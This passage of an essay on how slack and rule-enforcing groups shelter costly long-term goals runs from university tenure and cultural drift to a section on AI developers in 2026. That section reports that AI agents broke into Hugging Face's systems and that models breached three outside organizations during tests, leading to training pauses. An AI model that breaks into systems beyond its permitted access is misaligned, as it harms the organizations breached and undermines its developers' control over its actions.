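Rules that limit competition already exist in many places without a world government. In *Studies On Slack*, a later essay on Slate Star Codex, Alexander explains why some groups create such rules and others can't.

He imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye needs three parts that evolve one after another, each part makes an animal eat 1 per cent more, and none is useful without the others. If competition is perfect, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none, and eyes never evolve. If competition is looser, the slack lets a few animals with incomplete eyes survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the missing parts and outcompete all the other animals.

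No single animal can choose to compete less, because the others would eat its food. Alexander's answer is to have groups compete too, with each group enforcing rules on its members. The groups with the best rules win, and those rules may include some protection for members. Competition between groups goes wrong without enforceable rules. He describes an experiment in which scientists tried to breed insects that had fewer young by killing off any colony that grew too large. Instead they got insects that ate each other's young.

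Alexander's main human example is universities. A researcher whose job is reviewed every year will write five fashionable papers instead of starting on a hard problem, because a year's work on the hard problem would produce only half of its first stage. But universities compete to be famous for great research, so they can give good researchers tenure, a job for life, and let them work on hard problems. Alexander tells a similar story about Japanese carmakers, which tariffs protected until Toyota had found more efficient ways of making cars than the Americans had.

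In both stories, the shelter eventually benefits the group. Tenure costs a university money this year but is profitable over 30 years if the research is good enough, so it resembles the retailer's higher wages more than the plant in the town. Competition between groups would eliminate a rule that protected something the group never benefited from. But a university can't tell in advance which unusual projects will matter, so it has to shelter many that won't, along with whatever else the researchers care about. If AI became good at predicting which research would succeed, universities would have less reason to protect the rest.

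Tenure, like Apple's profits, helps only if whoever has it wants to use it well. One reader of the essay, phi, commented that a selfish researcher with tenure will play video games. Alexander offers no data on whether tenure improves research overall.

Firms sometimes make their own rules, with mixed results for others. Nintil praises the makers of cathode ray tubes, the glass screens in old televisions, for managing their industry's decline together when demand fell. But customers paid for the slack this created, and in 2012 the European Commission fined the companies almost 1.5 billion euros for the arrangement, which it judged to be price-fixing.

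Hanson has raised a deeper problem in his more recent writing on what he calls cultural drift. Cultures, like universities, have improved partly because those with bad habits lost out to others, in their case through war, famine or poverty. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, most of them are rich and safe, and their habits change quickly. Hanson fears that they will therefore drift into harmful habits that nothing will correct, and he gives falling birth rates as an example. Alexander's two-level competition would break down in such a world because the groups would face too little pressure to find good rules.

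Survival is a narrow standard for judging harm here. A culture with few children may be shrinking and still be a good place to live. But Hanson's concern fits Bertrand and Mullainathan's evidence that protected companies got weaker without anyone deciding they should.

### The AI developers

Companies that develop AI are a hard test for these ideas because they have plenty of money but face fierce competition. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If money were enough to let a company pursue costly goals, these companies could pursue almost any.

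Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had promised to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic could have paid its staff through a long pause, but it couldn't have recovered the lost time. The slack that mattered was its lead over its rivals, which works like a state's security margin. Heavily funded competitors can close that lead in a few months, however much cash the company has.

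Yet both companies paused some training later that year. In August, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organizations during tests, said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, after more trouble with its agents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved a model planned for October.

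Competing companies evidently have some room for choice. But these pauses followed public failures that had brought official investigations, so the companies were probably trying in part to avoid lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that pauses for that reason is protecting its business, much as the retailer does by paying good wages. OpenAI's September pause still looks costly, because Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September.

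The companies' leaders have asked for rules of the sort Alexander describes. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the companies can ignore it more easily than members of a university can ignore the university's rules.

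This history is good evidence that rivals can take away a company's choices even when it has plenty of money. It is little evidence about efficiency, because nothing suggests that waste had been protecting Anthropic's promise until February. Two badly run laboratories in a close race would put the same pressure on each other as two well-run ones. Efficiency might still matter indirectly. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May 2026, and if AI speeds up the work, each month of pausing gives up more progress than it used to. But the race got closer and the stakes rose over the same period, so the effects can't be separated using the events of 2026. An industry where firms adopted AI at different times while the number of rivals stayed the same would make a better test.
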